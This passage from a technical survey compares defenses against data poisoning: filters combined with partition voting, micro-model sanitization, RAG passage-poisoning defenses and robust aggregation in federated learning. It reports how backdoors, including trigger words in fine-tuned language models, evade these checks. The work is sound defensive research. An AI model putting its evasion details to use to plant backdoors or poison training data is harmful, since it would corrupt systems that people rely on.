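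The change would make some partitions much bigger than others, because some photo-sharing sites are very large. Models trained on different sites may also agree less often, which would shrink the certificate. An attacker can register new websites cheaply, so the company might count only sites that have existed for several years.

The company could reasonably run 100 models if it sorts each photograph once and stores the result. With only five classes, narrower networks should save more computation than they did on ImageNet. If the classifier has to run on users' phones, the company will probably have to use a filter and do without a proof.

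Coarse classes can still contain small groups. If the vehicles include 1,000 photographs of wheelchairs, each model trains on about 10 of them, though most models get fewer if the photographs come mainly from a handful of sites. The company should test the vote separately on wheelchairs and other uncommon vehicles. If the vote misclassifies them, the company can use fewer, larger partitions and accept a smaller certificate, or add verified photographs of wheelchairs to all 100 partitions.

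## Using a filter and a vote together

A defender with the resources to run both defenses can combine them, and the attacks that defeat one are often easier for the other to stop. For example, Wang and Feizi poisoned 384 of 1.28 million images with a 16-by-16-pixel black square. The backdoor succeeded 98.27% of the time against a single model and 97.25% of the time against a vote among 16 models.

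A filter should find these images easily. All 384 are labeled class 0, which has only about 1,300 genuine images, so almost a quarter of the class is poisoned. At that share, spectral signatures need the average features of poisoned and clean images to differ by only about 2.4 standard deviations.

Suppose the filter removes 93.1% of the poisoned images, as it did against BadNets on CIFAR-10, and leaves about 26. In Wang and Feizi's tests, an attack with 32 such images succeeded 70% of the time against one model and 22.5% of the time against a vote of 16. The filter alone might therefore leave an attack that works more than half the time, and adding the vote might cut that to about a fifth. This estimate is rough because the images that a filter misses may be more or less harmful than average.

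The vote helps most when the attacker makes the trigger harder to notice, as in Wang and Feizi's test with a single black pixel. To beat both defenses, the attacker needs poison that passes the filter and that a base model can learn from a few examples. Such poison may exist, since Narcissus images passed two of the three filters in the RPP table, but it is unknown how few a base model would need to learn the trigger.

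A person can also do the filtering. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) reports that people are good at spotting poisoned samples with changed labels, and much better at it than the automated methods of the time.

### Where to put the filter

The vote's certificate holds as long as the training sets with and without the attack differ by no more than a certain number of samples. If a filter runs first, the certificate applies to the filtered sets, so the defender must know how many differences remain after filtering. That number depends on whether the filter is fixed or data-dependent, a distinction that Steinhardt and colleagues drew for filters used alone.

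A fixed rule that judges each sample by itself cannot add any differences. If a sample is in both datasets, the rule makes the same decision both times, so only the samples that the attacker inserted or deleted can differ. If F(D) is the part of a dataset *D* that passes the rule, and ⊖ picks out the samples that are in one set but not the other, then

|F(D) ⊖ F(D′)| ≤ |D ⊖ D′|

The certificate therefore still holds, and it covers more insertions than before, because inserted samples that the rule rejects never reach the vote. A certificate of 9 covers nine insertions that pass the rule, plus any number that it rejects.

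A list of approved words is a fixed rule, and so is a minimum age for the account that uploaded a sample. SAGE is one too, because it scores each suspect image by comparing it only with the verified set. This holds only if the attacker can't influence the verified set. If experts pick the verified images from the suspect data, one inserted image could change which ones they pick, and therefore every score.

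A filter that discards little is especially useful before a vote, because each base model already trains on little data. Han and colleagues report that SAGE removed between 769 and 995 images from CIFAR-10, which would leave about 980 images for each of 50 models. In some of the same tests, EPIc removed about 9,200, which would leave about 815 per model. EPIc is also data-dependent, so running it before the vote could invalidate the certificate.

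Removing a fixed number of samples can also be safe, as long as each score depends only on the sample itself. Suppose the defender removes the 500 images with the highest scores. An inserted image either ranks below the top 500 and stays in the data, or ranks among them and is removed in place of a clean image. Either way, the filtered dataset gains one image. Removing a fixed percentage is slightly worse, because at 5% the filter also removes one more image for every 20 inserted.

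The defender can also filter each partition separately before training on it. The proof by Levine and Feizi allows the base model to be any deterministic function of its partition, and that function can include filtering. The filter may compute averages, train a preliminary model and remove whatever it flags, provided that it uses fixed random seeds and no suspect data from other partitions. An inserted image may then change many removal decisions, but they are all in one partition, so it can affect only one vote.

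A filter can easily break the separation between partitions. If its threshold is tuned on the whole dataset, or its features come from a model trained on all of it, a poisoned example in one partition can affect what the filter removes from the others. Levine and Feizi had to correct the same kind of mistake in the code that rescaled their images.

### One insertion, seven differences

A data-dependent filter that runs on the whole dataset can break the certificate. Suppose a filter gives each image a score and removes any image whose score is more than 3 from the class average. The class has 99 clean images with an average score of 0. The filter keeps three that score −2.98 and removes three that score 3.02.

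The attacker inserts one image with a score of 3. This raises the average to 0.03, so the filter now accepts scores from −2.97 to 3.03. It removes the three images at −2.98 and keeps the three at 3.02 and the inserted image.

One insertion has changed six removal decisions, so the filtered dataset differs from the earlier one by seven images. If the hash function assigns them to seven different partitions, seven base models may change. A vote with a certificate of 9 would still give the same prediction, but a second insertion with the same effect could bring the total to 14 differences, more than the certificate covers.

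The defender can repair the certificate by proving that one change to the data never alters more than *s* removal decisions. A certificate of ρ on the filtered data then covers

⌊ρ / (s + 1)⌋

changes to the original data. With ρ = 9 and s = 6, it covers one. For filters that train a preliminary model on the suspect data, such as RPP and SCR, a useful limit on *s* is hard to prove, because one sample can slightly change every score. A defender who runs such a filter on the whole dataset may still benefit from the vote but shouldn't claim the certificate. The tally would cover only changes made after the filtering.

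Ordinary data cleaning can cause the same problem. Many developers remove near-duplicates, keeping one image from each group of very similar ones. An inserted image that resembles images in several groups can merge those groups into one, so the cleaning tool drops clean images it would otherwise have kept.

### Filtering a hundred images at a time

Filtering inside the partitions leaves each filter with very little data. With 50,000 images, ten classes and 50 partitions, each filter has about 100 images per class. If the attacker gives 250 poisoned images the same label, each partition contains about five of them. The poisoned share of the class is the same as in the full dataset, but the filter has to detect the poisoned images in a much smaller sample.

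Suppose a defender runs spectral signatures on 512 independent features with equal variance. In a sample of *n* clean images, chance alone makes the variance in the widest direction appear larger than it really is, by a factor of about

(1 + √(512/n))²

If the 512 features are independent noise with variance 1, the largest eigenvalue of their sample covariance matrix is about 1.7 for the full class of 5,250 images but 10.3 for a partition of 105. A shift that stands out in the full class can therefore disappear in the noise of a partition. SPECTRE also cannot invert a covariance matrix of 512 features estimated from 105 images, so the defender would first have to reduce the number of features.

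Preliminary models are also worse when they train on only one partition. With 50 partitions of CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's base models were only 56% accurate, and a model that weak is unlikely to separate the classes well. The defender can instead take the features from a network trained on other, trusted data, as SAGE does.

RPP and HARVEY need a preliminary model that has learned the backdoor, and five images may be too few to train one. This may do little harm, because the base model trains on the same five images and may not learn the backdoor either.

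Partitioning could make at least one filter more effective. Koh and colleagues' nearest-neighbor detector removes samples that are far from their fifth-closest neighbor, so an attacker can defeat it with six identical samples. In a partition with five or fewer poisoned images, each one's fifth-closest neighbor is clean, and the detector can flag them. If the hash spreads 250 poisoned images at random, about 31 of the 50 partitions will have five or fewer. An attacker who can predict the hash could place six in each of 41 partitions, so the defender should keep the hash function's weights secret.

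Filtering in every partition also roughly doubles the computation, because each partition needs a preliminary model. A false positive rate of 5% leaves each base model with 950 images instead of 1,000. Filtering doesn't increase the certificate, since the proof already assumes that one poisoned sample controls a whole model. On clean data the certificate will probably shrink a little, because models trained on fewer images tend to agree less.

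Adding a filter to these voting defenses gives protection against attacks larger than the certificate covers. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* notes that the defenses do not filter data within partitions. An indiscriminate attack may therefore affect a base model much as it would affect a model trained on all the data, because the proportion of poisoned data is about the same.

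### Seventeen poisoned images against a certificate of 9

In the earlier example with 250 BadNets images, spectral signatures removed 233 and left 17. DPA with 50 partitions certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against nine changes, so the number of remaining poisoned images is nearly twice what that certificate covers. A minority of the test images would have a certificate of 17 or more, but even those certificates would not apply, because the filter ran on the whole dataset.

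A filter has to catch at least 241 of the 250 images, or 96.4%, to leave nine or fewer. RPP would leave about four at its 98.5% rate against BadNets and about 16 at its 93.7% rate against WaNet. The defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so neither figure can replace a proof.

Even a defender who knew the attack would need more than the filter's average catch rate. If a filter has an independent 97% chance of catching each poisoned image, it misses 7.5 on average but more than nine about 22% of the time. The misses are also unlikely to be independent, because images poisoned in the same way tend to pass or fail together. A small change in the filter's own data can matter as much. In *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset*, a single poisoned sample in the supposedly clean reference set disabled a state-of-the-art detector.

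In practice, the vote might still stop the attack. If the hash spreads the 17 images at random, they reach about 15 of the 50 models, and most of those models get only one. A model will seldom learn to respond to the patch from one BadNets image among roughly 1,000, but the defender would have to confirm this by experiment.

### Using disagreement between models to find poison

Models trained on separate data can also vote on the training samples themselves. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) used this idea to clean the training data of network sensors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. If the training traffic contains an attack, the sensor learns to treat it as normal and misses it later.

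They collected about 500 hours of traffic, cut it into slices of three to five hours, and trained a small sensor, or micro-model, on each slice. Every micro-model then judged every packet *P*, and the packet received the score

score(P) = Σ wᵢ · Lᵢ(P) / Σ wᵢ

Here Lᵢ(P) is 1 if micro-model *i* considers the packet abnormal and 0 otherwise. The weights wᵢ are either all equal or proportional to the number of packets in each slice. Cretu and colleagues removed packets that scored above a threshold *V* and trained one final sensor on the rest. They report that this raised the average detection rate fivefold.

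Suppose there are 100 micro-models with equal weights and *V* is 0.6. An attack that appears in eight slices can mislead eight micro-models. If the other 92 flag it, its score is 0.92 and the defender removes it. An attack that appears in half of the slices may score only 0.5 and stay in the data. In general, the method works only if the share of misled micro-models is below 1 − *V*.

To defend against attacks that persist over time, Cretu and colleagues proposed that several sites share their models of abnormal traffic. A packet that looks normal at one site but matches another site's abnormal model then gets a closer inspection. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues later studied how to calibrate and maintain anomaly sensors automatically, which otherwise takes a human expert.

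This approach produces a single model, so answering a query takes no more computation than usual, but the defender loses DPA's certificate. An inserted packet can change one micro-model, which votes on every packet in the dataset. With 100 equally weighted micro-models, this can move each score by at most 0.01, but many packets may be that close to the threshold *V*. The defender can still prove that ten insertions cannot change whether the filter removes a packet whose score is more than 0.1 away from *V*. This does not certify the final model's predictions, because that model also trains on any inserted packets the filter keeps.

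The method is less promising with DPA's random partitions. It works on network traffic because an attack usually affects only a few time slices, but DPA's hash spreads the poison over all the partitions. If most of the models learn the backdoor, they will agree with the poisoned labels. Splitting the data by date or source is better because it can keep an attacker's samples together. Egan and colleagues' more recent method for finding hidden preferences can detect an influence that reached every model, because it is based on what the models have in common.

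Weak base models would also cause many false alarms. With 50 partitions of CIFAR-10, the vote is right about 70% of the time on images its models have not seen. A filter that removed every training image whose label differed from the vote of the other 49 models would therefore discard about 30% of the clean images. It would also miss most clean-label poison, since the models would often agree with those labels. Rare groups would suffer for the same reason as in an ordinary vote. Cretu and colleagues deliberately removed rare but harmless traffic, which is reasonable for a sensor but bad for a classifier that must recognize rare road signs.

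Training models on separate parts of the data also reduces the computation needed to remove poison that a filter finds. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a paper on models that summarize text, includes a method called SISA among its baselines. The defender trains each model on a separate shard of the data and, after removing the detected poison, retrains only the models whose shards contained it. If the filter finds poison in three of 50 equal shards, this takes about 6% of the computation of full retraining. If it flags samples in every shard, the defender has to retrain every model and saves no computation.

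### Tests of the combination

Few, if any, published experiments have tested a filter together with partition voting on poisoned training data. In 2023, Wang and Feizi listed combined defenses as future work. A defender who wants to use both should train four versions of the system on the same poisoned data: one with neither defense, one with each defense alone, and one with both. The test should include an adaptive attacker who looks for poisoned examples that pass the filter and still work when each model receives only a few of them.

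The closest published evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a database or the web for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model. An attacker who gets a false passage among them can change the answer without touching the training data. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) combined a filter and a vote against this attack when one of ten passages was poisoned.

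Their filter uses attention, the weights that a language model gives to the parts of its input as it writes. A single passage that overrides nine others usually draws a disproportionate share of the attention. The filter computes each passage's percentage of the total and the variance of the ten percentages. If the variance is above 26.2, a threshold set using clean passages, the filter removes the passage with the largest percentage. If the other nine have equal percentages, the filter removes a passage only if it draws more than about a quarter of the attention.

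The vote comes from an earlier defense, Certified Robust RAG. The language model answers from each passage separately, so one false passage can corrupt only one answer. The system then combines the keywords in those answers.

The table shows averages over 18 tests, which covered three language models, three sets of questions and two existing attacks.

| Defense | Attack success | Correct answers under attack |
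|---|---|---|
| Vote alone | 7.5% | 56.3% |
| Filter alone | 5.9% | 60.9% |
| Filter, then vote | 1.22% | 58.7% |

The combination had a lower attack success rate than either defense alone in 17 of the 18 tests and tied with the filter in the other. The improvement is about as large as expected if the two defenses failed independently. In a separate test on two of the models, the filter removed the poisoned passage in 86% of the attacks that worked against an undefended system. If the vote fails on 7.5% of the remaining 14%, about 1% of these attacks get past both defenses.

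The filter alone gave slightly more correct answers, probably because the vote stops the model from combining facts from several passages. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require this, attacks succeeded 16% to 25% of the time against the vote alone. Choudhary and colleagues did not report HotpotQA results for the combination.

They also don't claim a certificate for the combination. Their filter compares the passages with one another, so a poisoned passage that survives may cause the removal of a clean one. With ten passages and one assumed to be poisoned, the filter removes at most one passage, which limits this damage. A filter on a training set has no such limit unless the defender adds one.

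Neither of the two attacks was designed to evade the filter. Choudhary and colleagues optimized poisoned passages against it, with full access to the model and the other passages. These attacks succeeded up to 35% of the time against the filter alone and took up to five hours of computing per question. They did not report an attack optimized against the filter and vote together. A passage that got past the filter would still face the vote, which held ordinary attacks to 7.5% success, but the vote might then have one fewer clean passage.

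## Filtering and averaging updates in federated learning

A filter that scores training samples needs access to them. In federated learning, the server doesn't have that access, because the participants, called clients, keep their data private and send only updates. A client may be a phone, a bank or a hospital.

Training runs in rounds. The server sends the current model, with parameters θ, to *K* clients. Client *i* trains it on local data, arrives at θᵢ and returns the update Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ. With plain averaging, known as FedAvg, the server then computes

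θ_new = θ + η · (Δ₁ + … + Δ_K) / K

where η sets how far the model moves in each round. The original version gives more weight to clients with more data, but security researchers often weight all clients equally, because a malicious client could claim to have an enormous dataset.

A malicious client can enlarge its update before sending it. If ten clients take part in a round, multiplying the update by ten cancels the division by *K*, so one client can move the model about as far as ten honest clients would together.

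The server can filter out suspicious updates or use robust averaging. Either way, it produces one model, and every client starts the next round from it. This leaves no model that the attacker can't influence, so the certificate from a vote doesn't apply. To get that kind of certificate, the server would have to sort the clients into fixed groups and train a separate model with each group.

Both defenses also require the server to read individual updates. Some systems encrypt them to protect the clients' data, and comparing encrypted updates is slow.

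### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose five clients, A to E, send updates for a model with two parameters. A to D are honest, though D has unusual data, and E is malicious.

| Client | Update | Squared distances to the two nearest updates | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| B | (2, 2) | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| C | (2, 3) | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| D | (5, 1) | 10 and 13 | 23 |
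| E | (15, −8) | 181 and 269 | 450 |

The four honest updates average (2.5, 2). With E included, the plain average is (5, 0).

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The values for the first parameter are 1, 2, 2, 5 and 15, so the median is 2. The values for the second are −8, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the median is also 2. The result is (2, 2), and in this example E couldn't have changed it by sending different numbers.

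The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. For the first parameter it drops 1 and 15, and the average of 2, 2 and 5 is 3. For the second it drops −8 and 3, leaving an average of about 1.67. E still has some influence, because its extreme values are dropped in place of others that would have been trimmed without it.

Krum looks at whole updates. With *n* clients, of whom the server expects *f* to be malicious, it works as follows:

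1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. Give each update a score by adding its distances to the n − f − 2 nearest others. With five clients and one expected attacker, that is two.
3. Choose the update with the lowest score and ignore all the others.

B has the lowest score, so the result is (2, 2).

Two of these rules work much like filters, although researchers usually classify them all as robust averaging. Trimming removes outliers one parameter at a time, and Krum removes every update except one. They differ from a sample filter mainly in that they discard something in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking. For example, if E were honest and sent (2, 2), the trimmed mean would drop both of D's values.

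### BackFed's tests of backdoors

A backdoor can build up over many rounds even if the damage in each round is limited. For some parameters, the honest updates differ in sign. If they are −2, −1, 1 and 2, a malicious client can set the median anywhere between −1 and 1 without sending an unusual value.

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a shared test system for such attacks because earlier papers had used different settings and sometimes faulty code. For instance, the published code for an attack called A3FL allowed pixel values that no valid image could have. Correcting this error made the attack much weaker.

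They divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients, with 10 taking part in each round. The attacker controlled 10 of the 100. Once the model had converged, the server chose clients at random for 300 rounds, so each round included one malicious client on average. Each malicious client poisoned 20 of every 64 images it trained on. In a separate test, the malicious clients took part in only one round but scaled up their updates.

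The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last 30 of 300 rounds. The A3FL and IBA attacks optimize the trigger instead of using a fixed patch. Robust Learning Rate reverses the change to a parameter when too few clients agree on its direction.

| Rule | Fixed patch, repeated | A3FL, repeated | IBA, repeated | Fixed patch, one scaled round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 96.9% | 100.0% | 99.4% |
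| Median | 59.5% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 31.9% | 100.0% | 75.8% |
| Robust Learning Rate | 11.3% | 64.5% | 60.8% | 0.0% |

The median and the trimmed mean failed against the repeated attacks. Dao and colleagues explain that a client with mostly clean data sends an update only slightly different from an honest one. The fixed patch worked better against the trimmed mean than against plain averaging, possibly because the trimmed mean dropped honest values that would have counteracted the backdoor. But with both defenses, the backdoor faded sooner once the attack stopped. Its success rate stayed above 50% for 263 rounds with plain averaging, compared with 20 with the trimmed mean and 6 with the median.

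Krum resisted the repeated fixed patch but failed in the scaled test. It should not select a lone scaled update, as E's score of 450 shows. Dao and colleagues attribute the failure to several scaled updates that were far from the honest ones but close to each other. Krum is meant to count more neighbors than the expected attackers can supply, so the round probably contained more malicious clients than the rule allowed for. An attacker with ten clients could cause this by concentrating them in a single round of ten.

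Krum's results also varied between datasets. On handwritten characters from 3,550 writers, it held the scaled attack to a 0.6% success rate. But a repeated attack that used rare images as triggers succeeded 96.5% of the time against Krum, compared with 91.6% against plain averaging.

No rule reliably stopped the optimized triggers. IBA succeeded at least 60% of the time against every rule on CIFAR-10 and at least 73% on the handwriting data, partly because its trigger can mislead a clean model. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything, and no way of combining updates can remove a weakness that honest training produces by itself. Robust Learning Rate did best against IBA on both datasets, but it severely reduced accuracy in a test without attackers, to 27.9% compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

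Detectors that remove suspicious clients before averaging did little better. Of the six tested on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum did best. It is a version of Krum that keeps several updates, another sign of how similar filtering and averaging are here. More than 80% of the updates it removed were malicious, and it cut the fixed patch's success to 12.2%. However, the server was given the number of malicious updates to remove in each round, which a real server would not have. On the handwriting data, only 26% of the updates that Multi-Krum removed in the same attack were malicious.

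### Poison spread over honest clients

Krum and similar defenses assume that most clients send clean updates. That can be false even if every client is honest. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies clients that jointly fine-tune a language model on data from public or crowdsourced collections. An attacker can poison those collections without controlling any client.

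Ten clients fine-tuned Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B on one of two sets of trivia questions for 100 rounds. Each client trained only an adapter (a small set of added parameters), and the server averaged the adapters. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a rare string such as "cf". When 10% of the data was poisoned and spread over the clients, the backdoor succeeded 93% to nearly 100% of the time. With 2% poisoned, it still succeeded more than 70% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed.

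To explain why these updates look normal, Zhao and colleagues describe the update of a client with some poisoned data as roughly

Δ ≈ (1 − λ) · Δ_task + λ · Δ_backdoor + noise

where λ is the contribution of the poisoned data. When λ is small, almost all of the update comes from the real task, and clients' updates differ from each other for many innocent reasons. Averaging cancels much of that random variation, but it doesn't cancel the backdoor part, because that part points the same way for every affected client. Once the model has learned the backdoor, the poisoned samples cause little further change, and affected updates become even harder to distinguish from clean ones.

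The five-client example shows why the number of affected clients matters. Suppose all five are honest, E sends (2, 2), and the backdoor adds 0.1 to the first parameter of each affected client's update. If A and B are affected, the median stays at 2. If C is affected too, it rises to 2.1. If all five are affected, the distances between their updates don't change, so Krum selects the same client as before and the extra 0.1 enters the model.

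Zhao and colleagues found a similar boundary. Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates, kept attack success near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. Both failed when more than half did. A third defense, which adds synthetic updates and then uses a rule such as the median, let attack success rise even when fewer than half did. Zhao and colleagues call existing defenses "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, but their results support that only when most clients have poisoned data.

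With no defense, the attack was weaker when the poisoned data was concentrated in fewer clients. At a poisoning rate of 10%, attack success was below 1% when one client in ten was affected and above 60% when four in ten were. If the 10% refers to each affected client's own data, part of this increase comes from having more poisoned data in total.

The researchers suggest that clients clean their own data, since the server can't. Each client could run one of the filters for training samples, but the filter would have little data to work with, as it would inside a single partition.

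### Filtering clients first, then averaging robustly

Some systems filter the updates and then combine the remaining ones with a robust rule, in case the filter missed some attackers. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, published a design of this kind in September 2026 that also protects clients against a dishonest server. It works in four steps:

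1. Each client scales its update to length 1 and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it, which fixes the numbers without revealing them.
2. The server adds the scaled updates and measures how closely each one points in the direction of the sum, using cosine similarity.
3. It excludes the updates whose similarity is below a threshold and averages the rest. An optional version gives more weight to updates with higher similarity.
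4. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that it followed these rules without learning what the updates contained.

The design avoids the median and Krum because proving that a server has sorted values correctly takes a lot of computation. At the sizes Lesaignoux and colleagues tested, the server could create its proofs within minutes, and the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes.

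They justify the two stages by saying that recent evidence shows such pipelines are particularly effective. For this they cite *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the new paper, so it is not independent support. They also cite FLAME, an older defense that filters clients by clustering. In the BackFed tests on CIFAR-10, FLAME found only 11.5% of the malicious updates in the fixed-patch attack, and the backdoor succeeded 84.2% of the time, more often than with no defense.

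FLAegis combines filtering with averaging and tests what each stage adds. The filter sorts each client's parameters into 45 bands of values, then looks for clusters of clients with similar patterns of bands. If it finds more than one cluster, it divides the clients into two groups and excludes the smaller one. The averaging stage then estimates, for each parameter, where the remaining clients' values are most concentrated, and uses that value.

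Mármol Campos and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten characters with 50 clients, under attacks meant to lower its overall accuracy. In the mimic attack, malicious clients all copy the unusual update of one honest client. In the min-max attack, they move their updates as far from the honest ones as they can without standing out.

| Attack | Malicious clients | Accuracy with both stages | Accuracy with the filter and a plain average |
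|---|---|---|---|
| Mimic | 10% | 83.6% | 77.5% |
| Mimic | 40% | 81.5% | 59.2% |
| Min-max | 10% | 83.3% | 80.9% |
| Min-max | 40% | 82.5% | 83.9% |

Robust averaging helps when the filter makes mistakes, but lowers accuracy by about a percentage point when it doesn't. The filter also helps, since accuracy with robust averaging alone fell to 78% under min-max and two similar attacks as the share of malicious clients grew.

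The largest improvement in the table comes partly from correcting a weakness in the filter itself. When the researchers skipped the sorting into bands, the filter identified every client correctly under the mimic attack, and accuracy with 40% malicious clients was 83.3%. But this version missed some min-max attackers, and accuracy under that attack fell to 77.5%. Neither version of the filter works against every attack, which is a reasonable argument for a second stage. However, the evidence comes from one dataset, and the attackers did not know how the server combined updates.

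The newer system's experiments used the filter followed by a plain average, so they don't test the second stage. Over three datasets and six attacks, this combination's accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points below that of an undefended model without attackers. The median with no filter did only slightly worse, losing 2.8 points, while FLAegis lost 1.8 and Krum 4.1.

Neither paper tested backdoors, so the evidence for combining the two stages covers only attacks on overall accuracy. A backdoor barely changes that accuracy, and in BackFed its updates were hard for most detectors to find. The filter and the robust rule could both fail when most clients hold a little poisoned data, because both treat the majority as normal.

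### Honest clients with unusual data

In the five-client example, the median and Krum both ignore D, even though D is honest. D might be a children's hospital among general hospitals. Its updates look suspicious because it has data the others lack. A filter for training samples treats rare images similarly, but here the server can't look at D's data to see why its update is different.

False alarms are common even when nobody is attacking. The FLAegis filter misjudged about a fifth of the clients when all 50 were honest. In BackFed's rounds without malicious clients, FLAME flagged 39.3% of updates and the BackdoorIndicator detector flagged 99.1%. Overall accuracy can hide these false alarms. Without attackers, FLAegis lost only about one percentage point of accuracy, which could mean that the excluded clients added little, or that the loss fell on a few clients whose data nobody else had.

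Robust averaging can reduce accuracy more. In BackFed's test without attackers, accuracy was 74.8% with the plain average, 70.8% with the trimmed mean, 68.2% with Krum and 54.1% with the median. The median did much less harm in the experiments by Lesaignoux and colleagues, so the loss depends heavily on how the data are divided and how the clients train.

Filters that always divide clients into two groups cause some of these false alarms. An optional version of the verifiable system sets its threshold at the average similarity, so some clients fall below it in every round unless all are equally similar. Lesaignoux and colleagues warn that forcing a split when everyone is honest could exclude up to half of the clients, and they propose an extra check for whether there are two groups. They also prevent clients from learning whether the server excluded them, because an attacker could use that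 information to adjust later updates. This keeps honest clients, such as the children's hospital, from finding out too.

In *EnCAgg*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to keep more of the unusual clients by using a few clients known to be honest. The server reduces each update to the two directions in which the updates differ most, then groups updates that lie close together, using the distance between known honest clients to decide what counts as close. A small generator model creates artificial updates around the edge of the honest group. If these connect an isolated update to the group, a second round of grouping includes it. The server discards the artificial updates before averaging.

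Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier defenses on two image datasets and one news recommendation dataset. The method assumes that malicious updates differ from honest ones more than honest ones differ from each other. A malicious update just outside the honest group might also be connected to it and accepted. If all the known honest clients are general hospitals, an honest update from a children's hospital may still be too different from theirs to be accepted.

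The server can measure part of this harm by recording how often it excludes each client. If it excludes the same client in most rounds, the operator can ask that client about its data before treating it as an attacker. Clients can also test each new model on their own held-out data and report the accuracy, which would show whether the model is getting worse for a few of them while the average stays the same. A malicious client could report false figures, so the operator shouldn't readmit a client based on its own report.
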